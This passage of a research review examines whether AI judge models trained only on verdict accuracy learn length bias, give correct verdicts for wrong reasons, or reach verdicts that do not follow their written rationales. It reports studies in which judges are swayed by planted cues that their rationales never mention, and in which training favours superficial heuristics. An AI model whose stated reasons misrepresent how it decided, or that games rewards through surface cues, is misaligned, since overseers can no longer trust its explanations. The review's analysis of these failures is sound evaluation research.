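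A third length test pairs a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with a long, incorrect chain of reasoning. Most models chose the incorrect reasoning in more than 90% of pairs, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in only 23.3%. Chen, Yao and colleagues count this as length bias, but they used questions for which no model they sampled had produced a correct chain of reasoning. A judge that can't solve a problem has some reason to prefer an explained answer to an unexplained one, so the result reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as length bias.

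### Better scores on a test of style

The most encouraging evidence comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark of about 4,000 samples. It tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content and resists differences in style. Whitehouse and colleagues report these accuracies for J1, its starting models and two kinds of model built from the same starting points:

| Model | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained as a judge | 54.0 | 69.5 |
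| Llama, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 69.3 | 80.8 |
| EvalPlanner (DPO on J1's pairs) | 68.1 | 82.1 |
| J1 (verdict-match reward) | 73.4 | 82.7 |

J1-8B gained 19.4 points. If verdict-match training generally taught judges to follow style, the score should have stayed level or fallen, so the gain is evidence against that idea, at least for J1's data. The gain may be partly due to how J1's pairs were made. For WildChat prompts, the worse response answers a distorted version of the instruction, so the label doesn't reflect anyone's preference for long answers. But answers to distorted instructions could still differ in length, and Whitehouse and colleagues don't report how often the better response was the longer one.

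Little of the gain is specific to the verdict-match reward. DPO on the same pairs produced 14.1 points of the 19.4-point gain at 8 billion parameters and all but 0.6 points of the gain at 70 billion. The distilled 8B model, which learned general reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 but was not trained as a judge, gained 15.3 points. In other J1 runs, changing the reward or prompt shifted the 8B score by up to 2.6 points.

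A single overall score also can't separate resistance to style from attention to content. A judge that learned to spot more errors but kept its old taste for length would improve on RM-Bench, because it would fall back on length less often. The bias audit contains a case in which the two measures part ways. Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge in several ways and measured both its RM-Bench score, counting only pairs judged correctly in both orders, and its average sensitivity to their 12 biases:

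| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Bias sensitivity | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.9 | 45.8 | 37.1 |
| Trained on ordinary pairs | 20.7 | 61.8 | 53.4 |
| Trained with added bias pairs | 10.8 | 59.3 | 49.7 |

Training on ordinary pairs raised the RM-Bench score by 16 points but removed less than a quarter of the bias sensitivity. Adding pairs aimed at the biases then almost halved the remaining sensitivity, while the RM-Bench score dropped slightly. A higher RM-Bench score is therefore weak evidence that a judge relies less on style.

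The run on ordinary pairs is close to the before-and-after comparison that the question requires. It used a short imitation stage followed by GRPO with a verdict-match reward and a penalty for wrong format. Averaged over all 12 biases, training reduced the judge's dependence on them without removing it, as it did for order in J1 and J4R. But Zhou, Huang and colleagues do not publish the trained judge's length score, so its dependence on length could have risen or fallen.

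None of these studies isolates the effect of verdict-match training on a judge's reliance on length. That would require training judges on two datasets that differ only in how often the longer response wins, then testing them separately on pairs where the longer response is better and pairs where the shorter one is better.

### Pairs that set length against quality

The added pairs that lowered bias sensitivity combine the better response from an ordinary pair with a worse one written by GPT-4o. The new response has subtle errors and an exaggerated biasing feature, such as extra length or confident wording. Zhou, Huang and colleagues got their best result with one added pair for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, sensitivity was 11.9%, no better than without added pairs, and agreement with the labels on RMB, a general benchmark, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

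In the added pairs, the feature always marks the worse response, so a judge can earn reward by treating length or confidence as a fault. The accuracies are consistent with that. The untrained model was right on 71.7% of the original test pairs and 61.4% of the rewritten ones, in which the worse response carries the feature. After training with the added pairs, it was right on 72.1% of the originals and 77.4% of the rewritten ones. A judge that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. Part of the gap may come from the check by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could have left clearer pairs in the rewritten set, but the judge trained on ordinary pairs was less accurate on the rewritten pairs (64.9%) than on the originals (73.1%). The sensitivity measure misses a reversed preference because it counts only verdicts that the rewriting turned from right to wrong.

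Chen, Yao and colleagues used a tree search to generate many solutions to each problem, then sorted them by length and correctness. They paired correct solutions with wrong ones in four ways: both short, both long, short correct with long wrong, and long correct with short wrong. If the last two kinds of pair are equally common, length does not predict which solution is correct.

They tested the pairs on two sizes of Qwen3-VL. They first trained each model by imitation on about 142,000 public preference pairs, adding 13,000 of the new pairs in some runs. In a separate run, they took the model trained only on the public pairs and trained it further by reinforcement learning with DAPO, on the 13,000 new pairs and 16,000 public ones. The last two columns are calculated assuming that every output names one response.

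| Judge | Right when the short response is correct | Right when the long response is correct | Picks the shorter response | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 76.9 | 40.3 | 68.3 | 58.6 |
| 4B, imitation on public pairs | 97.8 | 6.5 | 95.7 | 52.2 |
| 4B, imitation with new pairs added | 96.6 | 16.0 | 90.3 | 56.3 |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | 80.3 | 41.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 8B, untrained | 65.2 | 52.0 | 56.6 | 58.6 |
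| 8B, imitation on public pairs | 90.2 | 26.8 | 81.7 | 58.5 |
| 8B, imitation with new pairs added | 83.7 | 40.6 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | 73.2 | 51.4 | 60.9 | 62.3 |

Training on ordinary preference data gave these models a strong bias toward the shorter response, contrary to the usual account of length bias. The same happened with all four other starting models that Chen, Yao and colleagues trained. They don't report the lengths in the public data, so the cause is uncertain. The shorter response may have won more often in those collections, or the models may have learned to penalize the style of long reasoning, with its self-corrections and second attempts. In either case, a developer can't assume that a judge trained on preferences will favor longer responses, and has to measure the direction of the bias.

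Reinforcement learning undid almost all of that shift, but both judges still favoured short responses about as much as the untrained models did. Chen, Yao and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on public pairs alone, so the change may be due to the new pairs, the algorithm or both. The new pairs also made up almost half the data in reinforcement learning and less than a tenth in imitation. The judges output only a verdict, such as "Answer 1 is better", so we can't tell from this experiment whether a judge that writes a rationale would respond in the same way.

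## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

The swap and length tests use only a judge's verdicts. To test the rationales too, several research groups have had a strong language model grade them. The grader compares each rationale with a reference explanation of why the better response is better, and decides whether the judge gave the same reason.

### Comparing rationales with human explanations

HelpSteer3 suits this kind of grading because its annotators explained their preferences in writing. Wang, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare judges' rationales with those explanations on the validation set. Their grading method works as follows:

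1. The grader lists the core arguments in the human explanation, meaning those that could justify the choice on their own. If the human names a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake, only that error counts.
2. It lists the core arguments in the judge's rationale in the same way.
3. It matches the two lists. Two arguments match only if they make the same point for or against the same response, and each argument can match only once.
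4. It calculates an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's arguments that match and the share of the human's arguments that match.

Measured this way, the rate of flawed rationales behind correct verdicts was 44.2% for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MATH-500, almost no correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

The contrast with mathematics is partly due to the grading. For mathematics, Gemini compared each solution with a known one and assessed whether the reasoning was valid, so a sound solution by another method would presumably pass. But a judge that gives a sound reason the annotator didn't mention fails. The F1 score also penalizes a judge for adding arguments to the annotator's. Suppose the human names one fatal error, and the judge names it along with two other core arguments. One of the judge's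 three arguments matches, as does the human's only argument, so the F1 score is exactly 0.5. When Wang, Wang and colleagues use the score in training, they count a rationale as sound only if it scores above 0.5. If they used the same cut-off for the measurement, this rationale would count as flawed.

They tested several grading methods on 49 rationales they had labelled by hand as accurate or inaccurate. The table gives the percentage of labels each method reproduced.

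| Grader | Without a reference | With the human explanation (core arguments, F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5 | 73.5 |

The reference clearly helps. Without one, GPT-4o mini did worse than a coin flip, which would happen if it approved nearly every rationale and most of them were inaccurate. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 45 of 49, with a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 97%. If Gemini misgrades 8% of sound rationales and 8% of flawed ones, the true share of flawed rationales behind its own correct verdicts would be about 21% instead of the measured 26%, and the RM-R1 judge's share would be 43%. If it misgrades 19% of each, which matches the low end of that interval, the shares would be 11% and 41%. The finding for the RM-R1 judge therefore holds even if the grader is fairly poor, but the figure for Gemini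 is much less certain.

### Spurious correctness

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, turned the same idea into a benchmark. In their example, a user froze during a presentation. Response A sympathises and gives three pieces of advice as bullet points, while Response B discusses the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers A, but its reason is that the bulleted list is easier to scan. In the reference judgment, A is better because it acknowledges the user's feelings, while B is clinical and insensitive.

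Their grader, Gemini 3 Pro, first extracts from the reference the decisive factors behind the preference, ignoring polite or generic remarks. It then marks the judge's rationale correct only if the rationale explicitly identifies those factors. A rationale fails if it is vague (such as "A is more detailed than B"), includes an invented reason, or contradicts the reference. In the example, the decisive factor is empathy, so the rationale about bullet points fails.

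Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails:

S = (correct verdicts with a failed rationale) / (all correct verdicts)

If a judge is right on 75 of 100 pairs and its rationales for 30 of those 75 pairs fail, S is 40%. Lai and colleagues also report the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching rationale. This share equals accuracy × (1 − S), which is 45% in this example.

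HelpSteer3 has several human reviews of each pair, which Gemini 3 Pro merges into one reference explanation. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have only labels, so Gemini 3 Pro writes the reference justification from the two responses and the label.

### Before and after verdict-match training

Lai and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B before and after training with the verdict-match reward. They used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older algorithm that GRPO adapts. PPO compares each reward with a learned estimate, not with a group's mean as GRPO does. The training data combined public preference pairs, code, mathematics and HelpSteer3. Each cell gives the percentages before and after training.

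| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Correct verdict with matching rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 → 72.9 | 45.8 → 44.6 | 39.5 → 40.4 |
| 8B | RewardBench 2 | 82.7 → 89.2 | 24.6 → 25.9 | 62.4 → 66.1 |
| 8B | PPE-Preference | 62.2 → 63.7 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 34.1 → 33.5 |
| 14B | HelpSteer3 | 74.1 → 75.5 | 40.0 → 46.9 | 44.5 → 40.1 |
| 14B | RewardBench 2 | 87.9 → 88.1 | 20.1 → 29.0 | 70.2 → 62.5 |
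| 14B | PPE-Preference | 65.2 → 65.7 | 36.9 → 45.7 | 41.1 → 35.6 |

At 14 billion parameters, training raised spurious correctness by 7 to 9 points on every benchmark, while accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points. The newly correct verdicts are too few to explain the rise in spurious correctness. Even if all of them on HelpSteer3 had flawed rationales and nothing else had changed, spurious correctness there would have reached only about 41%.

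Luck doesn't explain this either. By the earlier coin-flip formula, the share of correct verdicts that were lucky would have fallen from 35% to 32% on HelpSteer3 and barely changed on the other two benchmarks. But the 14B judge gave the reference's reason less often, even as it became slightly more accurate.

In the 8B run, by contrast, spurious correctness changed by between −1.2 and +2.2 points. On RewardBench 2, the judge gave correct verdicts with matching rationales more often than before, because its accuracy rose by 6.5 points. Lai and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the verdict encourages superficial heuristics. Their 14B run supports this, but their 8B run suggests only that training left the existing mismatch between verdicts and rationales in place. There was only one run at each size, so the difference may not be due to model size.

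A second before-and-after test compared a judge's reasons with human ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, trained a Qwen3 judge on HelpSteer3 using GRPO and the verdict-match reward. GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate reasons, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven. The judge lists its own reasons, and a grader scores how well each human reason matches one of them, using each reason at most once. The researchers call the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers "rationale consistency", which is unrelated to consistency across response orders.

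After training, the share fell from 0.2505 to 0.2108 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.2385 to 0.1677 on 207 creative-writing examples from a different group of annotators. All models had to list the same number of reasons in the test, so shorter lists can't explain the drop. The two studies share a family of starting models and some training data but differ in algorithm, grader and references. Both found that rationales moved away from the reference.

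Wang, Liu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 label each reason by type of flaw. Reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of the list. Reasons about style alone and reasons that nobody could check against the responses also became more common. They report that the judge dropped laborious verification in favour of easier cues. The reward is a plausible cause, since a detailed check gets the same reward as a vaguer rationale that leads to the same verdict.

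Wang, Wang and colleagues found similar language in a judge they had trained only on verdicts. Its rationales for the HelpSteer3 validation set contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs and relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". A judge trained with an added reward for matching human explanations used 4,436. The researchers don't give a count for the starting model, so the gap may exist because the added reward widened the vocabulary, not because verdict training narrowed it.

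### Released judges and general models

Lai and colleagues also ran their benchmark on general models and on judges released by other groups. "Thinking" means the model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained with a verdict reward* | | | | |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |
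| RM-R1-32B (DeepSeek-R1 distilled) | 73.2 | 50.7 | 25.0 | 46.5 |
| RM-R1-32B (Qwen2.5-Instruct) | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| *General models* | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8 | 44.8 | 27.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.5 | 34.9 | 19.3 | 33.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 16.2 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9 | 24.9 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.5 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
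| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 varies by 7.4 points across the table, while spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. The judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* has the highest rate of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks. The two RM-R1 judges were trained with the same reward, but their rates differ by 18 points on HelpSteer3. The one with the lower rate was first trained to imitate rationales from stronger models, which may have taught it to write more specific ones, but the two judges also started from different models. Lai and colleagues did not measure those starting models, so we can't tell from these rows how much of the mismatch came from verdict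 training.

Stronger general models mostly have lower rates, although GPT-OSS-120B has a higher rate on HelpSteer3 than Qwen3-4B with thinking. Thinking before the verdict usually helps a judge state the reference's reason. It lowers the rate for Qwen3-4B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but raises it for DeepSeek-V3.2 on every benchmark.

One case from Wang, Liu and colleagues shows how models of similar accuracy can differ in the reasons they give. A user asked for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a 100-character limit. The human annotators preferred Response B because Response A omits the product name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, though they also noted that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 counted the characters, identified the missing name and gave three of the four human reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but gave none of those reasons.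 It praised B's emoji and its heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

### Whether the reference is right

Gemini 3 Pro got the best scores in the study by Lai and colleagues, but it also wrote the references and graded the rationales, so its scores are suspect. On PPE-Preference it agreed with the human choice on only 62.7% of pairs, yet just 1.6% of its correct verdicts had a failed rationale. People can make the same choice for different reasons, so a near-perfect match with the human voters' actual reasons is implausible. More likely, Gemini 3 Pro gave the same reasons as a judge that it had written in the references. Its lead doesn't seem to extend to the whole Gemini family, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about the same on HelpSteer3 as the thinking versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

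The prompt for writing references from labels tells the model to support the given winner and, if the responses don't differ materially, to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justifies the label. For such pairs, the reference may be a justification invented for an arbitrary human choice, and a judge that picks the same winner for its formatting could then pass.

These weaknesses matter more when ranking models than when comparing a judge before and after training, because that comparison uses the same references and grader both times. They could still distort the comparison if training moved the judge's style away from Gemini's without making its reasons worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured a drop against human explanations, which makes this less likely.

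Both groups checked their graders. Lai and colleagues had people grade 53 rationales from Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, all with correct verdicts, and Gemini 3 Pro's grades agreed closely with the human grades (F1 of 0.90). Wang, Liu and colleagues found that scores from two graders, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1, were almost identical (R² = 0.983). Both checks test only whether the grader can match a rationale to a reference. The human graders in the first check used the same Gemini-written references, so they would have repeated any error in them. The 49 hand labels from Wang, Wang and colleagues are a better test because they record whether the rationale itself was accurate.

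Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object to references more generally, because a valid rationale can differ from the reference, and one that resembles it can rely on unsupported claims. Lai and colleagues concede that several valid arguments may lead to the same preference, but they consider this mostly a theoretical problem. Strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely fail their benchmark, which Lai and colleagues take as a sign that good preference data has a fairly objective underlying logic.

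That reply assumes that agreement among models is evidence of correctness. A study from law gives reason to doubt this. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three language models graded the quality of legal reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another far more (α = 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than the people did (α = 0.09), but each model correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The correlation is low partly because the average score of three people who barely agree is a noisy standard. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that even the best models recovered only about 40% of human reasons, and concluded that models can't yet replace people as a source of reference rationales.

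The measured rate also depends on the method. On HelpSteer3, Wang, Wang and colleagues find a flawed rationale behind 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, while Lai and colleagues find one behind 12.4%, although its accuracy is nearly the same in both (82% and 78%). The F1 score penalises extra arguments, whereas the three-step grader mainly checks whether the decisive factor appears, and the references also come from different authors. Rates from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared, and neither directly estimates how often a judge reasons badly.

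Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting an error in a correct answer. They then know why the flawed version is worse, so the reference doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives the correct answer, the flawed version and the type of error. It accepts a rationale only if the judge identifies that error, and rejects generic praise or a different error. Ebadian and colleagues used the same approach for their altered experiment designs. The method works best when one answer contains a definite mistake, and is harder to apply to a choice between a sympathetic reply and a clinical one.

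Sun and colleagues evaluate rationales without comparing them to references. Models check whether a rationale's claims are supported, cover the issues that matter, and together justify the verdict. A model that hasn't seen the rationale lists the issues, so the result depends on that model's biases, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important point, and measured how often the judge repeated a claim that the edit had made false. With their training method, this rate fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for a Llama judge and from 30.5% to 7.3% for a Qwen judge. The editing test can detect a rationale that ignores the responses, which a single comparison with a reference might miss.

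None of these methods shows which feature determined the verdict. Suppose one judge chooses the sympathetic response because it came first and another chooses it for its empathy, but both write that the bullet points are easier to scan. Both rationales would fail, although only the first judge used a shortcut. If the first judge had written about empathy instead, it would have passed. Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term usually reserved for a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals. A mismatch between two explanations is not evidence of hidden goals. Lai and colleagues infer that the Reward Reasoning Model judge often bases its decisions on unreliable heuristics, but their results show only that its stated reasons often differ from the references. Sun and colleagues state that their own tests don't establish whether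 a rationale reflects how the model reached its decision.

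## Whether the verdict depends on the written rationale

A judge model may base its verdict on a rationale that graders would fail, or write one they would pass when its verdict is already settled. In the second case, the rationale has no effect on the verdict. To test for an effect, researchers have to change or remove the rationale and see whether the verdict changes.

### Cutting the reasoning short

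Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, ran such a test on models trained with a reward that depends only on the final answer. Their tasks are general reasoning puzzles, not judging. They measure the causal importance of the reasoning in four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning, which is T tokens long, and then its answer.
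2. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k tokens and force an answer. The probability of the original answer at that point is p(k).
3. They compare p(k) with p(T), the probability after the full reasoning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is 0 when they are identical.
4. They average the result over every k from 1 to T.

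A score near 0 means the model was about as likely to give its answer before reasoning as after it. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether another model could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the text and have GPT-4o mini solve the problem twice, once from the question and the reasoning and once from the reasoning alone. The score is 1 if the two answers match. Incomplete reasoning can also score 1, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

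Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check, such as small sudokus and matrix manipulations. They also ran experiments with two other sizes of Qwen2.5 and with Llama-3.2-3B. In the main experiment, outcome-only training lowered causal importance on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17, so it weakened the link between reasoning and answer on about half the tasks.

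They then trained a second model to answer directly, without reasoning. On the tasks where the reasoning model had ended below 0.15 on both measures, the direct model was on average 5 points more accurate. On the other tasks, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate.

Both measures rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Where the gain was smaller, sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks. A pairwise judge that guesses is right about half the time, so training can hardly add more than 50 points, and the trained judges in earlier sections mostly gained far less. If the pattern carries over from puzzles to judging, the gains from verdict-match training are in the range where reasoning often gets worse.

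Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was a short imitation stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model learned from reasoning written by o3-mini with the final answers left out. They applied it to eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. The figures below are approximate values at the end of training.

| Imitation examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
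|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without imitation and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. This fits the comparison of the two RM-R1 judges, where the judge trained with an imitation stage gave the reference's reason more often.

The second remedy adds causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. The sufficiency reward could have taught the model to repeat the question in its reasoning, but sufficiency still improved when the researchers removed such repetitions before scoring.

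### Cues that the rationale never mentions

Another way to test a judge is to plant an irrelevant cue in its input. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added a sentence about each response, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)". They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. Then they swapped the labels and measured how often the judge picked the first response each way. The table gives both percentages.

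| Judge | Label on first response, then reversed | ELI5 | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | New, old | 72 → 42 | 77 → 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New, old | 58 → 42 | 77 → 73 |
| GPT-4o | Human, language model | 45 → 41 | 78 → 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Human, language model | 56 → 50 | 83 → 61 |

The largest shift was 30 points, for GPT-4o with the date labels on ELI5. These are net shifts, in which flips in opposite directions cancel, so the number of changed verdicts may be higher. The smallest shifts, of about 4 pairs in 100, could be due to chance.

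No rationale in any condition mentioned the label. The judges instead credited qualities such as clarity and completeness. But the prompt required them to choose before giving a rationale, so the rationale could not have affected the choice. Judges trained with the verdict-match reward usually write the rationale first, but the experiment tested only two general models.

When the rationale comes before the verdict, it may affect the verdict even if it doesn't mention the cue. A judge might write more favorable sentences about a response because it is labeled "new", and those sentences might then decide the verdict. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that hints reasoning models never mentioned had a subtle, cumulative influence on their reasoning text, which persisted after the researchers removed the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025)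 also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make the verdict depend on evidence written beforehand. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries, mostly paraphrases with the same content. The researchers gave the models false labels saying that one summary came from a language model and the other from an older program, then revealed the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction. In the researchers' alternative procedure, the models first wrote notes with quotations but no verdict, could not edit them later, and scored the summaries from the notes alone. With this procedure, they changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

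Part of that drop may come from ties. When the summaries had no labels, judges using the locked notes called 82% to 94% of pairs equal, while judges using the ordinary prompt almost never called a pair equal. None of the five models was a judge trained on verdict matches.

### Rationales that contradict the verdict

If a rationale argues for one verdict and the judge gives the other, the verdict evidently did not follow from the rationale. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) saw this in *OS-Oracle* while training a critic for agents that operate a computer. The critic reads the task, the history, a screenshot and the agent's next action. It then writes a rationale and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the action is correct. During GRPO training, it sometimes wrote a rationale that supported the action and then answered "No".

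Training included an extra reward for agreement between the written reason and the verdict. A program counts words in the reason that appear on a positive list, such as "valid", and on a negative list, such as "incorrect". The higher count determines whether the reason is classed as positive or negative, and Qwen3-8B classifies it if the counts are equal. The reward is 1 if this classification matches the verdict. Its weight is 0.05, compared with 0.9 for a correct verdict.

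GRPO's normalisation helps explain why such a small weight can work. When all 16 rollouts in a group give the same verdict in the correct format, only the agreement reward can differ between them. If the verdict contradicts the reason in just one rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of −3.87, however small the weight.

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, measured the same problem in models that answer questions about images, a general reasoning task rather than a judging one. GPT-5 marked an output as inconsistent if the conclusion of the reasoning differed from the final answer or if it found no conclusion in the reasoning. Inconsistency persisted throughout GRPO training and often became more common. To reduce it, they added an agreement reward from a small classifier that scores whether the reasoning supports the answer. The table compares ordinary GRPO with GRPO plus this reward,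 using Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the last four rows.

| Test | Inconsistent outputs (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-use actions (Wu and colleagues) | 9.5 → 0.4 | 66.1 → 65.3 |
| PuzzleVQA (Cao and colleagues) | 16.3 → 3.4 | 76.1 → 76.6 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 12.5 → 2.5 | 31.3 → 31.8 |
| MathVista | 9.9 → 6.5 | 67.9 → 69.3 |
| CVBench | 8.1 → 7.4 | 77.8 → 78.2 |

(The table omits a fifth benchmark, MathVision, because Cao and colleagues give two incompatible inconsistency rates for ordinary GRPO on it, 15.8% and about 61%.)

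On the 738 examples in the computer-use test, contradictions fell from about 70 to 3, and correct verdicts fell by 6. However, Wu and colleagues used the same rule to measure agreement and to assign the reward, so the critic may partly have learned to choose words from the right list. They also don't report agreement before GRPO, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the contradictions.

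The classifier worked less well on small models. On PuzzleVQA, all of the 2-billion-parameter model's outputs were inconsistent without the reward, and 99.9% were inconsistent with it. On MathVista, a 3-billion-parameter model's inconsistency rate rose from 10.1% without the reward to 15.1% with it. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may write reasoning too empty to support any answer.

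They also found that the classifier's score could dominate the advantage when it was added directly to the other rewards. On three benchmarks, adding it directly cut inconsistency to about 1% or less, but accuracy was 1 to 2 points lower than with their full method, which normalises the two rewards separately and gives the agreement reward a smaller weight.

On PuzzleVQA, about 78% of the inconsistent outputs under ordinary GRPO still had the right final answer, so the model could often reach it without following its written reasoning. The agreement reward raised the share of outputs that were both correct and consistent by 11 points but raised overall accuracy by less than 1 point, so most of the improvement came from matching reasoning to answers that were already right. The answers may now follow from the reasoning, or the model may have learned to write reasoning that fits an answer it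 has already reached. Either would earn the reward, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning.

### Judges with and without reasoning

If rationales had no effect on a judge's verdicts, removing them would not change its accuracy. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested this with three small Qwen3 models whose long reasoning, or "thinking", can be switched off. They showed the models each RewardBench pair in both orders. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model.

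| Qwen3-4B | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: chat | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| Accuracy: hard chat | 60.1 | 78.8 |
| Accuracy: safety | 84.2 | 87.7 |
| Accuracy: reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 |
| Consistency when the order changes | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Consistency when the worse response is made wordier | 73.9 | 83.5 |

Thinking helped most on difficult comparisons and took only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. It also made the model less sensitive to response position and length. It helped far less on safety, where a written rubric without thinking reached 95.3%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety with or without thinking. Thinking didn't reduce every bias. When the prompt named a response's supposed author, consistency on hard chat fell from 85.7% to 83.7%.

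Strong models may need the rationale less. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares judges that explain themselves first with the same judges giving only a verdict. Removing the explanation generally made judgments less consistent. On the harder test set, Qwen3-30B degraded by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

These are general models, but two training experiments suggest the same for judges. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced the UnifiedReward-Think judge, reports that GRPO worked less well when the judge gave only its final answer. Xiong and colleagues' judge of reasoning steps also scored much lower when they trained it without a rationale. In the puzzle experiments, a similar gap appeared on tasks where the reasoning had a measurable role. This is evidence that verdict-trained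 judges' rationales are not purely decorative. But a judge trained without a rationale is a different model, so the comparison can't show how much a judge trained with one relies on it.

### A test for verdict-trained judges

None of these experiments truncates, replaces or removes the rationale of a finished judge trained with the verdict-match reward and records the effect on the verdict. The closest interventions on judges act on internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) changed the verdicts of 41 open models by editing these activations. They could also locate and switch off pathways that carry position and length bias, but they state that they have not shown which information a judge used to reach its own verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), activations recorded before the verdict predict whether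 it will change when the answers are reordered, but this does not test whether those activations cause the change.

The probabilities at the verdict token would not settle whether the verdict depends on the written rationale. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that when a judge reasons first, its reasoning already contains the verdict and the verdict token only repeats it. The verdict may have come from the reasoning, or an earlier choice may have shaped both the reasoning and the verdict.

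A direct test would put the same pairs through the starting model and the trained judge, in both orders, and intervene on the rationale in three ways:

| Intervention | If the rationale is decorative | If the verdict follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Force a verdict before any rationale | Same as the final verdict | Often different |
| Insert a rationale that favors the other response | Verdict stays | Verdict changes |
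| Swap the responses and insert the original rationale with the letters A and B exchanged | A judge that prefers a slot picks the same slot | The judge picks the same response |

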